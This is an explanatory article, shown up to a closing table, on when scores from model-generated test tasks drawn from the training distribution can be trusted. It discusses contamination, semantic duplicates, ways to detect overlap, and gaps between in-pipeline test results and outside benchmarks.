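# Model-Generated Test Tasks Matched to the Training Distribution: When Their Scores Can Be Trusted

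## What a test score estimates and how generated test sets are built

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to find out what an AI model can do. For a long time, people wrote the tasks or collected them from real work, but strong AI models now write many of them. Such a model, called the generator, can produce thousands of tasks with answer keys or grading code, which developers use to train and test other models. The test tasks often come from the same generator as the training tasks and have the same mix of task types, so if 30 percent of the training tasks concern log analysis, 30 percent of the test tasks do too. How much to trust a score on such a test depends on what people take it to show.

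Training on tasks takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show an existing model successful attempts at tasks and adjust its weights to make it more likely to produce the same steps. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe a task as a prompt plus a grader. The task runs inside an environment, which consists of the actions open to the model and the surroundings, such as a file system or a mock shopping site, that determine what those actions do. The grader relies on an answer key, which may be a correct value, a reference solution or a program that inspects the finished work. A test needs the same parts, so the same environment can be used for both training and benchmarking.

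A held-out set consists of tasks that developers keep out of training and reserve for testing. Test tasks are in-distribution when they come from the same population as the training tasks, with the same mix of task types.

### Why developers generate their tests

The plainest reason to generate test tasks is money. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a single reinforcement learning task at 200 to 2,000 dollars, so a 500-task test would cost between 100,000 and a million dollars. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, generated test questions for half a cent and 0.38 minutes each. The comparison favors generation because these were multiple-choice questions with no environment to build. But generation keeps its advantage in scale for harder material. Terminal-Bench 2.0, the standard human-written test of whether an AI agent can get work done at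 a computer's command line, has 89 tasks, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, produced 3,255 command-line tasks without human annotation.

Public benchmarks also become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its observed ceiling and their scores are no longer statistically distinguishable. Of the 60 benchmarks it examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation. Leakage is a separate problem. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a leading test built from real software fixes, and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Every frontier model it probed could reproduce some of the reference fixes or problem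 details from memory. OpenAI also audited 138 often-failed problems and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them.

Fresh tasks deal with leaked text, but it is much less clear whether they deal with saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, while fully synthetic ones are still too new to judge. Some saturated benchmarks may need better scoring more than they need new tasks. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored released runs of eight benchmarks and traced much of the saturation to pass-or-fail grading. On one of them, ALE-Bench, the contest score separates the top ten agents, but all ten tie when they are graded only on whether they beat the median human.

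A better argument for generation is that many skills have no public test. A company whose agent checks invoices cannot publish its customers' invoices, and nobody else has written an invoice test that fits its rules. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging synthetic agent tests, lists the usual obstacles to using records of real use: they contain sensitive data, or there are too few of them, especially before a product launches. The alternative is to pay experts to write private tasks, which OpenAI calls resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. The need for new tests is also growing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's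 dilemma*, remarks that the field has a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to make meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

Developers match the test to the training mix partly because it takes almost no extra work. The pipeline is already running, so they only have to hold back some of its output. The better reason is that matching makes a drop in score easier to interpret. Suppose a model passes 80 percent of its training tasks and 60 percent of the test tasks. If the shares of task types are the same in both sets, the model has probably learned things specific to the tasks it trained on. If the test has a larger share of hard types, that alone could explain the drop, and the developer cannot tell whether it does.

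### Building the test set

Most pipelines follow similar steps. Developers first list the task types and set the share each will get, which they can do without counting what users ask for. Gandhi and colleagues randomly sample task categories, complexity levels and scenarios (such as a data analyst processing spreadsheets) for each prompt. *Fisher-R1* (2026), on agents that carry out statistical hypothesis tests, arranges its training tasks in a grid of six factors: statistical method, subject area, sample size, effect size, prompt style and random seed. *6GAgentGym* (2026), on network management, sets the shares of three difficulty levels at 30, 45 and 25 percent.

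*OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports that a model asked to invent tasks from scratch tends to produce infeasible or unoriginal ones. Its pipeline therefore has Claude Opus 4.6 browse a pool of existing tasks, skills and files for ideas and log each proposal in a shared database to avoid duplicates. Agents then keep only the best and most varied proposals.

Each surviving idea needs an environment and an answer key. In Endless Terminals, the generator writes the starting files and a recipe for a container, a sealed-off virtual computer. The pipeline builds the container, runs checks, and returns any errors to the generator for up to three rounds. The generator then writes a second set of checks for the finished job, using details hidden from the tested model, and the pipeline confirms that these checks fail before work begins. In Fisher-R1, the simulation that produces a dataset also runs the proper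 statistical method on it, and the result becomes the key. In *AgentAtlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all 1,342 test items and their correct labels, so the key is the generator's judgement rather than the result of a computation.

Generated answer keys contain mistakes. For *QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents on synthetic tasks, four graduate students checked 50 generated grading scripts and found two that would not run and six with rubric errors. Some of the faulty scripts required things the task never mentioned. Such an error matters more when the same generator produces both the training and test tasks, because a model can learn in training to provide the unrequested extra and then earn credit for it on the test, even though no user wants it.

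The generated tasks are then filtered. Gandhi and colleagues let OpenAI's o3 model attempt each task 16 times and keep the task if at least one attempt succeeds, which discards roughly half the candidates. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SKT*, screen for tasks that are too easy. They study Agent Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular kind of job. A mid-sized model tries each task five times, and if three or more attempts earn full credit, the task goes back to the generator to be made harder. They also run each task with and without the skill to check that the skill helps.

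Filtering removes defective tasks, but it also changes the population of tasks that the test represents. After filtering, Gandhi and colleagues are left with only the command-line tasks that the generator produced and o3 can solve in 16 tries. Tasks that o3 fails to solve in those tries are missing from both the training set and the test set, so the test score cannot reflect a model's failures on them.

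Finally, the developers set some tasks aside for testing, most simply by holding back a random sample of the finished tasks. Tan and colleagues instead built their test, SkillEval, by running their pipeline again on skills that do not occur in the training data. Its 100 tasks match the training set only loosely. Tasks needing one, two and three skills make up 38, 32 and 30 percent of the training set but 30, 46 and 24 percent of the test. *SkillRet* (2026), which tests how well models find the right skill for a request, does not take its test queries from the training pipeline. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the test queries and a Qwen model wrote the training queries, so that no model could benefit from one generator's style.

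### Three populations, four claims

Interpreting a score on a generated test set involves three populations of tasks: the distribution the training tasks came from, the generated test tasks, and the target tasks, which are the ones people want to know the model's performance on, usually tasks from real use. A good generation pipeline can make the test tasks a faithful sample of the training distribution, but this does not by itself bring either of them closer to the target tasks.

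Test tasks written by people can also differ from real use. *TerminalWorld* (2026) compares its real-world command-line tasks with the expert-written ones in Terminal-Bench and finds that Terminal-Bench badly under-represents everyday developer work, such as managing cloud infrastructure.

Labels like "in-distribution" are incomplete unless they specify in what respect, because a test can match the training tasks in one way and differ in another. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trains agents on generated tasks set in the six websites of WebArena, a benchmark whose test tasks people wrote. WebArena therefore tests these agents on familiar websites with new instructions. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) has an "out-of-domain" test built from groups of scenarios absent from training, but it is still a same-pipeline test, meaning that the generator and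 procedure that made the training tasks also made the test tasks.

People use scores to back at least four different claims, and a test that is fair for one can be quite unfair for another.

The learning claim is that the model has learned the training distribution, and not just the particular tasks it saw. A matched, generated test is the right way to check this, because a held-out sample from the training distribution is the standard measure of whether learning worked. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, call the separation of training and test sets a fundamental principle of machine learning. If n test tasks are an independent random draw from the training distribution, and the model has not trained on them, its average score s is an unbiased estimate of its expected score on the whole distribution. For pass-or-fail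 tasks, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). A score of 73 percent has a standard error of 4.4 points on 100 tasks and 1.0 point on 2,000 tasks, and generating the tasks makes a test of that size practical.

An outside benchmark, made by other people or by another procedure, cannot show whether the training worked, because a low score may mean either that the training failed or that it succeeded at something else. Gandhi and colleagues report that a small Qwen model rose from 10.7 to 53.3 percent on their held-out tasks. This is good evidence that the training worked, even though the model gained far less on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A fair test of learning needs new tasks from the same source as the training tasks, in the same proportions. The main threat to such a test is a semantic duplicate, a training task that is worded differently from a test task but teaches the model enough to solve it.

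The transfer claim is that training helped beyond the training distribution. To test this fairly, the developer must score the model before and after training on tasks that differ from the training tasks in whatever respect the developer says the model has learned to handle. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open model, reports separate checks of task difficulty and generalisation. To see whether its synthetic tasks were hard enough for training, the team sampled 50 of them; the model that had generated them scored 12 percent and the best closed model scored 62 percent. To see whether training on such tasks generalised, the team trained a model on them alone and tested it on other tasks. Fisher-R1 likewise keeps a separate benchmark, P-Bench, out of training.

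The level claim, that the model will score about this well in use, is much more demanding. It requires target tasks in the proportions users bring them, graded by a standard users would accept. A developer who tells a customer that an agent gets 73 percent of jobs right is making this claim, whatever test the figure came from.

The ranking claim, that model A is better than model B, is in one way easier to support, because the scores can be far from the truth as long as their order is right. *YourBench* (2025) used its generator to remake seven subject tests from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, at a cost of under 15 dollars. Models scored lower than on the originals but ranked in the same order. SynAE has one metric for the difference in success rates between real and synthetic tasks and another for agreement in rankings. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering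 Agents* (2026) uses known differences between models to check its tasks. It finds that 64 tasks sampled from its training corpus separate models of known capability, and takes this as confirmation that the tasks measure something real. That is reasonable for models far apart in ability, but it gives little evidence about how well the tasks would rank two close competitors, one of which has trained on the corpus.

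### Where the gap between two scores comes from

The level claim can be put into arithmetic. Let S_G be a model's score on the generated test and S_D its score on the target tasks. For each task type k, let w_k be its share of the generated test and v_k its share of the target tasks, and let s_k^G and s_k^D be the model's scores within that type on the two sets. Each overall score is a weighted average:

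S_G = Σ w_k s_k^G and S_D = Σ v_k s_k^D

Now add and subtract Σ w_k s_k^D, the score the model would get on target tasks if they came in the generated test's proportions. The difference between the two scores becomes

S_G − S_D = Σ w_k (s_k^G − s_k^D) + Σ (w_k − v_k) s_k^D

The first sum is the within-type gap, which arises when, for example, the model does better on generated log analysis tasks than on real ones. The second is the mix gap, which arises because the two sets hold different proportions of easy and hard task types. The following invented example has three task types and uses human-written tasks to represent the target tasks.

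| Task type | Score on generated tasks | Score on human-written tasks | Share in training mix and generated test | Share in target tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log analysis | 80 | 60 | 50% | 20% |
| Invoice checking | 70 | 40 | 30% | 30% |
| Schedule planning | 60 | 30 | 20% | 50% |

The score on the generated test is 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 73. On human-written tasks in the same shares, it is 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 30 = 48. On human-written tasks in the target shares, it is 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 39. The developer therefore sees a score 34 points higher than the user gets, of which 25 points are the within-type gap (73 − 48) and 9 are the mix gap (48 − 39).

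Matching the test's shares to the training mix does not reduce the 25 points, because it does not change how well the model does on a real log or a real invoice. It removes the 9 points only if the training mix is the same as the target mix. Adding ten thousand more generated tasks would make the estimate of 73 very precise, but it would still be 34 points too high.

The split depends on the order of correction. A developer who first reweights the generated results to the target shares gets 67, a fall of 6 points, which leaves a within-type gap of 28 points. The total is 34 points in either order. The split also depends on how finely the developer divides the task types. If "log analysis" covers both ten-line and ten-thousand-line logs, and the generator produces too many short ones, that difference in mix will show up as a within-type gap.

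Tan and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation on real tests, with tasks grouped into types by the number of skills they need. Using the same agent software on both tests, their trained Qwen3.5-9B model scores 72.5 on SkillEval and 15.8 on SkillsBench, an outside benchmark. Its SkillsBench score is 16.9 on one-skill tasks, 20.7 on two-skill tasks and 12.1 on tasks with three or more. Weighting those three scores by each type's share of SkillEval gives 17.5. The mix of skill counts thus accounts for under 2 of the 57 points between the tests, and the other 55 come from score differences on tasks of the same type. Most of the gap existed before training, when the model scored 55.2 on SkillEval and 5.8 on SkillsBench, so most of it must come from how hard the two tests are or how strictly they are graded.

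A large gap does not distort a comparison between two models if both have the same gap. The difference between their scores on the target tasks equals the difference on the generated test minus the difference between their gaps. Suppose a rival to the model in the table never trained on the generator's tasks and scores 65 on the generated test and 45 on the target tasks. Its gap is 20 points, compared with 34 for the model in the table, so the rival is 8 points behind on the generated test but 6 points ahead on the target tasks. Similarly, when one model is tested before and after training, its gain on the generated test equals its gain on the target tasks plus any change in its gap. Equal gaps are plausible when neither model has a connection to the generator, and least plausible when only one has trained on the generator's tasks.

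## Overlap between generated test tasks and training tasks

A developer who holds back some of the generator's tasks can promise only that the model did not train on those exact tasks. The model may still have trained on tasks that are almost the same, because the generator can write the same task twice in different words, and a random split can put one version in the training set and the other in the test set.

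Suppose a test task reads "Count the failed logins per user in auth.log." A training task can overlap with it in four ways.

| Kind of overlap | Training task |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | Count the failed logins per user in auth.log. |
| Rewording | For every account, tally the rejected sign-ins recorded in auth.log. |
| Semantic duplicate | Write a script that counts any chosen type of event per user in auth.log. |
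| Shared template | Count the 404 errors per address in access.log. |

Chen and colleagues use "exact contamination" for a test item that has an exact copy in the training data, and "syntactic contamination" for one that appears there after a superficial change, such as a synonym or different punctuation. In their example of syntactic contamination, the test version of a short programming exercise differs from the training version only in an added opening sentence, which tells the model that it is a helpful code assistant.

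Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if the two share the same logical core, even if the training item is more general. One of their examples comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. The test problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training item asks for the largest sum of any run of neighboring numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the two problems become the same, and one well-known algorithm solves both.

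Tasks share a template when the kind of input, the steps of the solution and the form of the answer stay the same while the names and numbers change. Two such tasks need not be semantic duplicates. For example, a model that can count failed logins per user in one log can probably count 404 errors per address in another, but it may misread the second log because the line format is different. No sharp line separates semantic duplicates from tasks that merely share a template, so any count of either depends on where someone draws it.

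### Why one generator returns to the same templates

If a developer sends a language model the same prompt 4,000 times in separate calls, the model samples from the same distribution of tasks each time, without access to the other calls' outputs. The most probable ideas therefore recur with different names and numbers. Filtering can narrow the range further, because task templates that the generator handles reliably pass more often than ones it tends to get wrong.

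Developers can vary the prompt, as Gandhi and colleagues do by sampling a category and a scenario for each task, but tasks that share a category or scenario will still repeat each other. For *CHIMERA*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 list topics in eight subjects and then write problems for each topic, which produced 9,225 problems on 1,179 topics, or nearly eight per topic. Two models checked that each problem was well-posed and its answer correct, but a problem can pass both checks while closely resembling an earlier one. This resemblance does not affect Zhu and colleagues' results, because they tested their model on outside benchmarks. But if they had held back a random tenth of the problems as a test, almost every test problem would have had a training problem on the same topic.

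A simple formula shows how quickly templates recur. Suppose the generator has K templates, all equally likely, and the developer trains on n tasks. The chance that one training task has a different template from a given test task is 1 − 1/K, and the chance that all n do is (1 − 1/K)^n. The expected share of test tasks whose template occurs in training is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/K)^n

With 5,000 templates and 4,000 training tasks, the share is about 55 percent. It would be 18 percent with 1,000 training tasks and 98 percent with 20,000. The size of the test set does not appear in the formula, so adding test tasks does not reduce this share.

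Real generators use some templates more often than others. If template i has probability p_i and there are n training tasks, the share of test tasks whose template also appears in training is Σ p_i (1 − (1 − p_i)^n). Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 templates produce half of all tasks and the other 4,500 produce the rest. With 4,000 training tasks, the share is 98 percent for test tasks from popular templates and 36 percent for those from rare ones. The overall share is 67 percent, compared with 55 percent if all templates were equally likely. With 20,000 training tasks, the same imbalance lowers the overall share from 98 to 95 percent, because some rare templates are still missing from the training set.

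The imbalance also affects what the score measures. In the 4,000-task example, half of the test score comes from templates the model has trained on four times on average.

A developer can estimate the overlap without knowing K. The hard part is labelling each training task with its template. The share of training tasks whose template occurs exactly once is then an estimate, called the Good–Turing estimate, of the chance that the generator's next task will have a new template.

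### Searching for shared wording

The most common check searches for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A program puts the test and training texts into the same format, for example by lowercasing them, then splits them into overlapping runs and searches for matches. Many developers treat a single shared run of 13 words as contamination.

Jaccard similarity gives a degree of overlap instead. It is the number of n-grams that two texts share divided by the number of distinct n-grams across both. "Count the failed logins per user in auth.log" and "Count the failed logins per host in auth.log" each contain six three-word runs. They share three of these and have nine distinct runs in total, so their similarity is 3/9, or 0.33. The reworded task in the table above shares no three-word run with the test task, so its similarity is 0 even though it asks for the same thing.

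In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword test questions until an n-gram check no longer flagged them. In one arithmetic problem about ducks, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day", and a search for shared 10-word runs found nothing. Training on reworded questions raised a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, from 28.7 to 95.3 percent. Accidental overlap would rarely be this heavy, since the model trained on a version of the whole test. But the experiment showed that a model can learn a test's answers from text that passes the usual filter.

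N-gram checks also raise false alarms. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions that match only because both offer the same four combinations of "True" and "False" as answers. Generated tasks are especially prone to false matches because a pipeline often attaches the same instructions about file names and output formats to every task.

Both kinds of error appear in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026). Zhang and colleagues trained a model to work through very long documents inside a harness, the software that manages what the model sees and which tools it can call. For each of eight benchmarks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed synthetic training tasks that had different content but could be solved by the same program. Zhang and colleagues then measured the overlap between the real benchmark questions and the training task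 descriptions in two ways. J3 finds each real question's highest three-word Jaccard similarity to any training description, then averages these values. H13 counts the real questions that share at least one 13-word run with any training description.

On four parts of the CTC-Bench benchmark, J3 is 1.000 and all 475 questions share a 13-word run with the training descriptions. The instructions are identical because they are generic, such as a request to find every pair of contradictory claims, but the documents are different. Zhang and colleagues therefore note that H13 does not by itself measure contamination. On BrowseComp-Plus, which tests search over a large collection of web pages, J3 is 0.021 and none of the 830 questions shares a 13-word run. Yet the training tasks for that benchmark were built to suit the same search-and-verify program as the real ones. Both measures capture shared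 wording and give little indication of how much the tasks' solutions overlap.

The measures can also disagree with each other. On CorpusQA, which asks for statistics drawn from many reports, J3 is 0.315, but all 81 questions share a 13-word run with the training descriptions, which retain the benchmark's rule about revised figures. On OOLONG-Real, which asks about transcripts of role-playing games, J3 is 0.810, but 232 of 577 questions share such a run. The three benchmarks with the lowest J3 had the smallest gains when the team fine-tuned a model on worked solutions to the synthetic tasks, though this pattern disappeared when they used reinforcement learning.

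### Searching for shared meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Programs usually compare two lists a and b by their cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. For example, using lists of only two numbers, if the test task is (0.8, 0.6) and its rewording is (0.6, 0.8), their similarity is 0.96. A different task about the same log file might be (1, 0), which has a similarity of 0.8 to the test task.

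Choosing a similarity cutoff is difficult. In this example 0.9 works, but another log task that needs a different solution could easily score 0.95. Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often pairs at different similarity levels were duplicates. The rate was under 1 percent below a similarity of about 0.35, climbed steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60 to 85 percent above 0.8. A cutoff of 0.8 would therefore flag many pairs that are not duplicates and miss every duplicate below it. Translation can also hide a match. Yang and colleagues point out that an embedding model without multilingual training may place a question far from its Chinese version.

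An LLM judge is a language model that compares two tasks and classifies them as duplicates or not. A good judge can detect that one algorithm solves both the binary-string problem and the list problem above, although their wording is very different. But comparing every pair usually takes too much compute, so Yang and colleagues proposed first using an embedding search to find the few training items closest to each test item, then having the judge compare the test item with only those. This method misses any duplicate that the search doesn't return.

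A recent check of generated training tasks illustrates how much the choice of search method matters. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, compared 1,535 generated command-line tasks with 3,251 test items in 12 benchmark groups. They first looked for identical texts and shared runs of 13 or 14 words. They then computed Jaccard similarity on five-word runs and TF-IDF similarity, which compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight. For mathematics, they looked for shared eight-symbol runs in formulas. An LLM judge then read the full task descriptions for the closest pairs found by each method.

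Zou and colleagues found no exact matches. The highest Jaccard similarity was 0.006 and the highest TF-IDF similarity was 0.083. The judge classed none of the 190 pairs as contaminated.

This is good evidence that the training set contains no copies or light rewordings of the benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence about semantic duplicates, because every method that chose pairs for the judge relied on shared words or symbols. The 190 judged pairs also came from about 5 million possible ones, with at most 20 for any benchmark group. Checking more of the closest training items can reveal many more duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the closest training item was a semantic duplicate for only 28.4 percent of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. When they checked the 100 closest items in each training dataset, 75.9 percent of the problems had at least one semantic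 duplicate.

Zou and colleagues also told the judge not to count shared tools, knowledge or common work patterns as contamination. This rule is reasonable for outside benchmarks, where the worry is that a particular test item has leaked. But when the same pipeline generates both the test and training tasks, shared templates are the most likely overlap, and this rule would leave them uncounted.

### What a search of Olmo 3's training data found

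Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely search it for duplicates. Olmo 3's training data is public, and Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of it, consisting of a 1 percent sample of the pretraining text and everything used in later training. They embedded each piece of text and compared it with the items in several benchmarks. For MBPP and CodeForces, a Gemini model judged up to 100 of the closest matches per item in each of five training datasets, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked the pairs the first one flagged.

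They found semantic duplicates for every MBPP problem and for 75.9 percent of CodeForces problems. The CodeForces figure is probably too low under their definition, because they searched so little of the pretraining text and the judge missed some duplicates. In a check against 190 hand-labelled pairs, the judge recognized at least 96 percent of copies and equivalent tasks but missed 30.4 percent of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5 percent of the pairs that were not duplicates.

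The definition is broad, however. In 63 percent of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 43 percent of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements differ and only the algorithm is the same. Many MBPP problems, such as computing the volume of a sphere, are also so basic that any large collection of code would contain them. Someone who thinks learning a standard algorithm is fair preparation for a test would count far fewer of these pairs as contamination.

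Standard filters removed very few of the confirmed pairs. The best single filter, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, looks for shared strings of 50 characters. It removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3 percent of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9 and 0.6 percent, respectively. The Olmo team had already filtered the data, so some easily matched pairs may have been removed before the count. Even so, exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, remained in Olmo's reinforcement learning data, an error the team has since fixed.

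Spiesberger and colleagues also ran training experiments to test whether duplicates raise scores. The experiments used MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. The researchers split each benchmark in half at random and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or newly made semantic duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original items from both halves and on a control benchmark from a related area. If scores rise on the unseen half but not on the control, they call the result shallow generalization.

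| Benchmark | Score before | Trained on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | 66.0 | Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | Semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
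| MBPP | 46.4 | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

The table shows the most heavily altered duplicates for MuSR and the paraphrased ones for ZebraLogic. Other ZebraLogic duplicates did no better, and one combination of changes lowered scores on both halves by more than 8 points.

The MuSR result matters most for generated tests because MuSR's stories are themselves generated from logic trees by a pipeline. A random split of MuSR therefore closely resembles a test set generated by the same pipeline as the training tasks. Training on versions of 125 mysteries raised the model's score on the other 125 by more than 20 points, as much as on the first 125. The model evidently learned something that all the mysteries have in common. Some of the gain came from the quality of the worked solutions. In a shorter run on exact copies, the score reached 82.5 with solutions from a weaker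 model, GPT-4.1 mini, and 87.1 with Claude's.

Similarity alone did not produce these gains. When the team trained on the items in Olmo's data that were most similar to the benchmark but not duplicates of it, MuSR and MBPP scores barely changed and the ZebraLogic score fell to 22.9. This is a weak test for MuSR, because Olmo's data contained nothing much like a MuSR mystery.

Duplicates make up only a small part of the training data, so the team also tested a more realistic proportion. They estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given test item. They took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5 each scored 11.4 points higher on the unseen mysteries than the same models trained without duplicates, and Qwen3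 scored 9.9 points higher.

The Olmo result is weaker than the Qwen results. Its p-value was 0.037, no gain was visible after five passes, and part of the difference arose because the comparison model got worse. Calling the dose natural is also hard to justify for this benchmark, because the rate comes from simple coding exercises and the search found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's data. Duplicates made up 5 percent of the training examples, which would be high for a web corpus, but a developer who trains on generated tasks and tests on others from the same generator may well exceed that share.

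The evidence that the gains are shallow is much weaker than the evidence that they occur. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored 28 percent when guessing would give about 24. A model that close to chance could get somewhat better at solving mysteries without its score changing. The control for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions rather than logic puzzles, and many of the "unseen" ZebraLogic items were already in Olmo's training data. The control for MBPP was HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, and semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, which looks like ordinary transfer. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge these problems and recommend controls on which the model scores well above chance.

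### Benchmarks the generator has already read

Overlap can also enter through the generator's training. A strong model has usually been trained on public benchmarks and on web pages that discuss and solve them. When a developer asks it for a short Python exercise, it may reword a benchmark problem. Yang and colleagues found a likely case in CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by GPT-3.5 that contained rewordings of 12.8 percent of HumanEval's problems. It is hard to tell whether GPT-3.5 reproduced those problems from its training data or generated the same simple exercises independently, but the effect on the HumanEval score of a model trained on CodeAlpaca is the same.

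Generated tasks can be altered versions of old benchmark items, which undermines two kinds of test. A developer who trains on generated tasks and then uses a public benchmark as an outside check may have trained on that benchmark without ever opening it. A newly generated test may also contain altered benchmark items, which would give an advantage to any model trained on the benchmark. Comparing the test tasks only with the developer's own training tasks would not reveal these items.

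Some developers do this deliberately. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a separate public portion of each target benchmark and asked it to design training tasks with the same kind of solution. They excluded the evaluation tasks, but their model was still training for those particular benchmarks, so its gains on them are weaker evidence of how well it does other long-document work.

### Is learning a template leakage?

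Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap to call contamination. Yang and colleagues want reworded test items removed from training data. Chen and colleagues also count rewordings as contamination, but they describe the question as open because it is hard to tell whether a model solves a reworded item by recall or by reasoning. The case for leakage is even weaker when tasks share only a template, since a programmer who learns an algorithm from one problem and recognizes that it solves another has learned something useful and hasn't cheated.

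Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a more general objection, that developers may not need models that can handle unfamiliar tasks if they can bring all common tasks into the training distribution. They accept this objection as valid, but reply that developers who take this approach should say openly that they have given up the usual separation of training and test data. They add that training on common tasks may still not enable a model to handle new ones.

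Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear which claim the score is meant to support. Suppose 55 percent of test tasks have a template that occurred in training, and the model scores 90 percent on those and 50 percent on the rest. Its overall score is 0.55 × 90 + 0.45 × 50 = 72 percent.

For the learning claim, 72 is a fair figure if the test tasks are independent draws, because the generator's next thousand tasks would repeat the training templates just as often. The draws are not independent if the pipeline writes several variants of each seed task and a random split puts variants of the same seed in both sets. The test tasks then resemble training tasks more closely than new tasks would, and the score is too high. Even with independent draws, copies and rewordings are a problem for this claim, because the model could solve them having learned only the particular tasks it saw.

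The relevant figure for the claim that the model's skill transfers to new kinds of task is at most the 50, and a developer can measure it only by keeping whole templates out of training. The claim about the model's level of performance depends on which tasks users bring. If a company's invoices all follow templates that the model has practiced, template learning is what the company needs, and 90 may be the better forecast. If only a fifth of users' tasks follow such templates, the forecast drops to 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58, even assuming that real tasks are no harder than generated ones.

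Shared templates can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a model trained on the shared templates scores 72 on the whole test but only 50 on tasks with new templates. A rival without that training that scores 60 on both shared and new templates would be 12 points behind on the whole test but 10 points ahead on the new templates.

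## Gains on same-pipeline tests compared with gains on outside benchmarks

A model trained on generated tasks usually does better on new tasks from the same pipeline, whether it has learned a broad skill or only how to handle that pipeline's tasks. Testing it on an outside benchmark before and after training helps distinguish the two. The outside gain is usually smaller, but how much smaller depends heavily on how one measures gains.

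### Endless Terminals on three test sets

Gandhi and colleagues' Endless Terminals pipeline generates a command-line task, builds its container, adds tests to check the finished work, and discards the task if o3 cannot solve it. The largest task categories are file operations and log management.

The team trained three small models on these tasks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each model had at most 16 turns per task and earned a reward of 1 if its finished work passed the tests and 0 otherwise. The team then evaluated the models on three test sets. The first was a development set held back from the same pipeline. The second came from OpenThinker, a separate project that trains terminal agents, and includes general software engineering work such as resolving reported issues. The third was Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has human-written tasks. The training tasks are older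 than Terminal-Bench 2.0, so they cannot include copies of its tasks.

| Model | Own development set | OpenThinker development set | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 to 18.2 | 0.0 to 1.0 | 0.0 to 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 to 53.3 | 3.9 to 8.5 | 2.2 to 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned | 42.6 to 59.0 | 9.7 to 10.2 | 1.1 to 6.7 |

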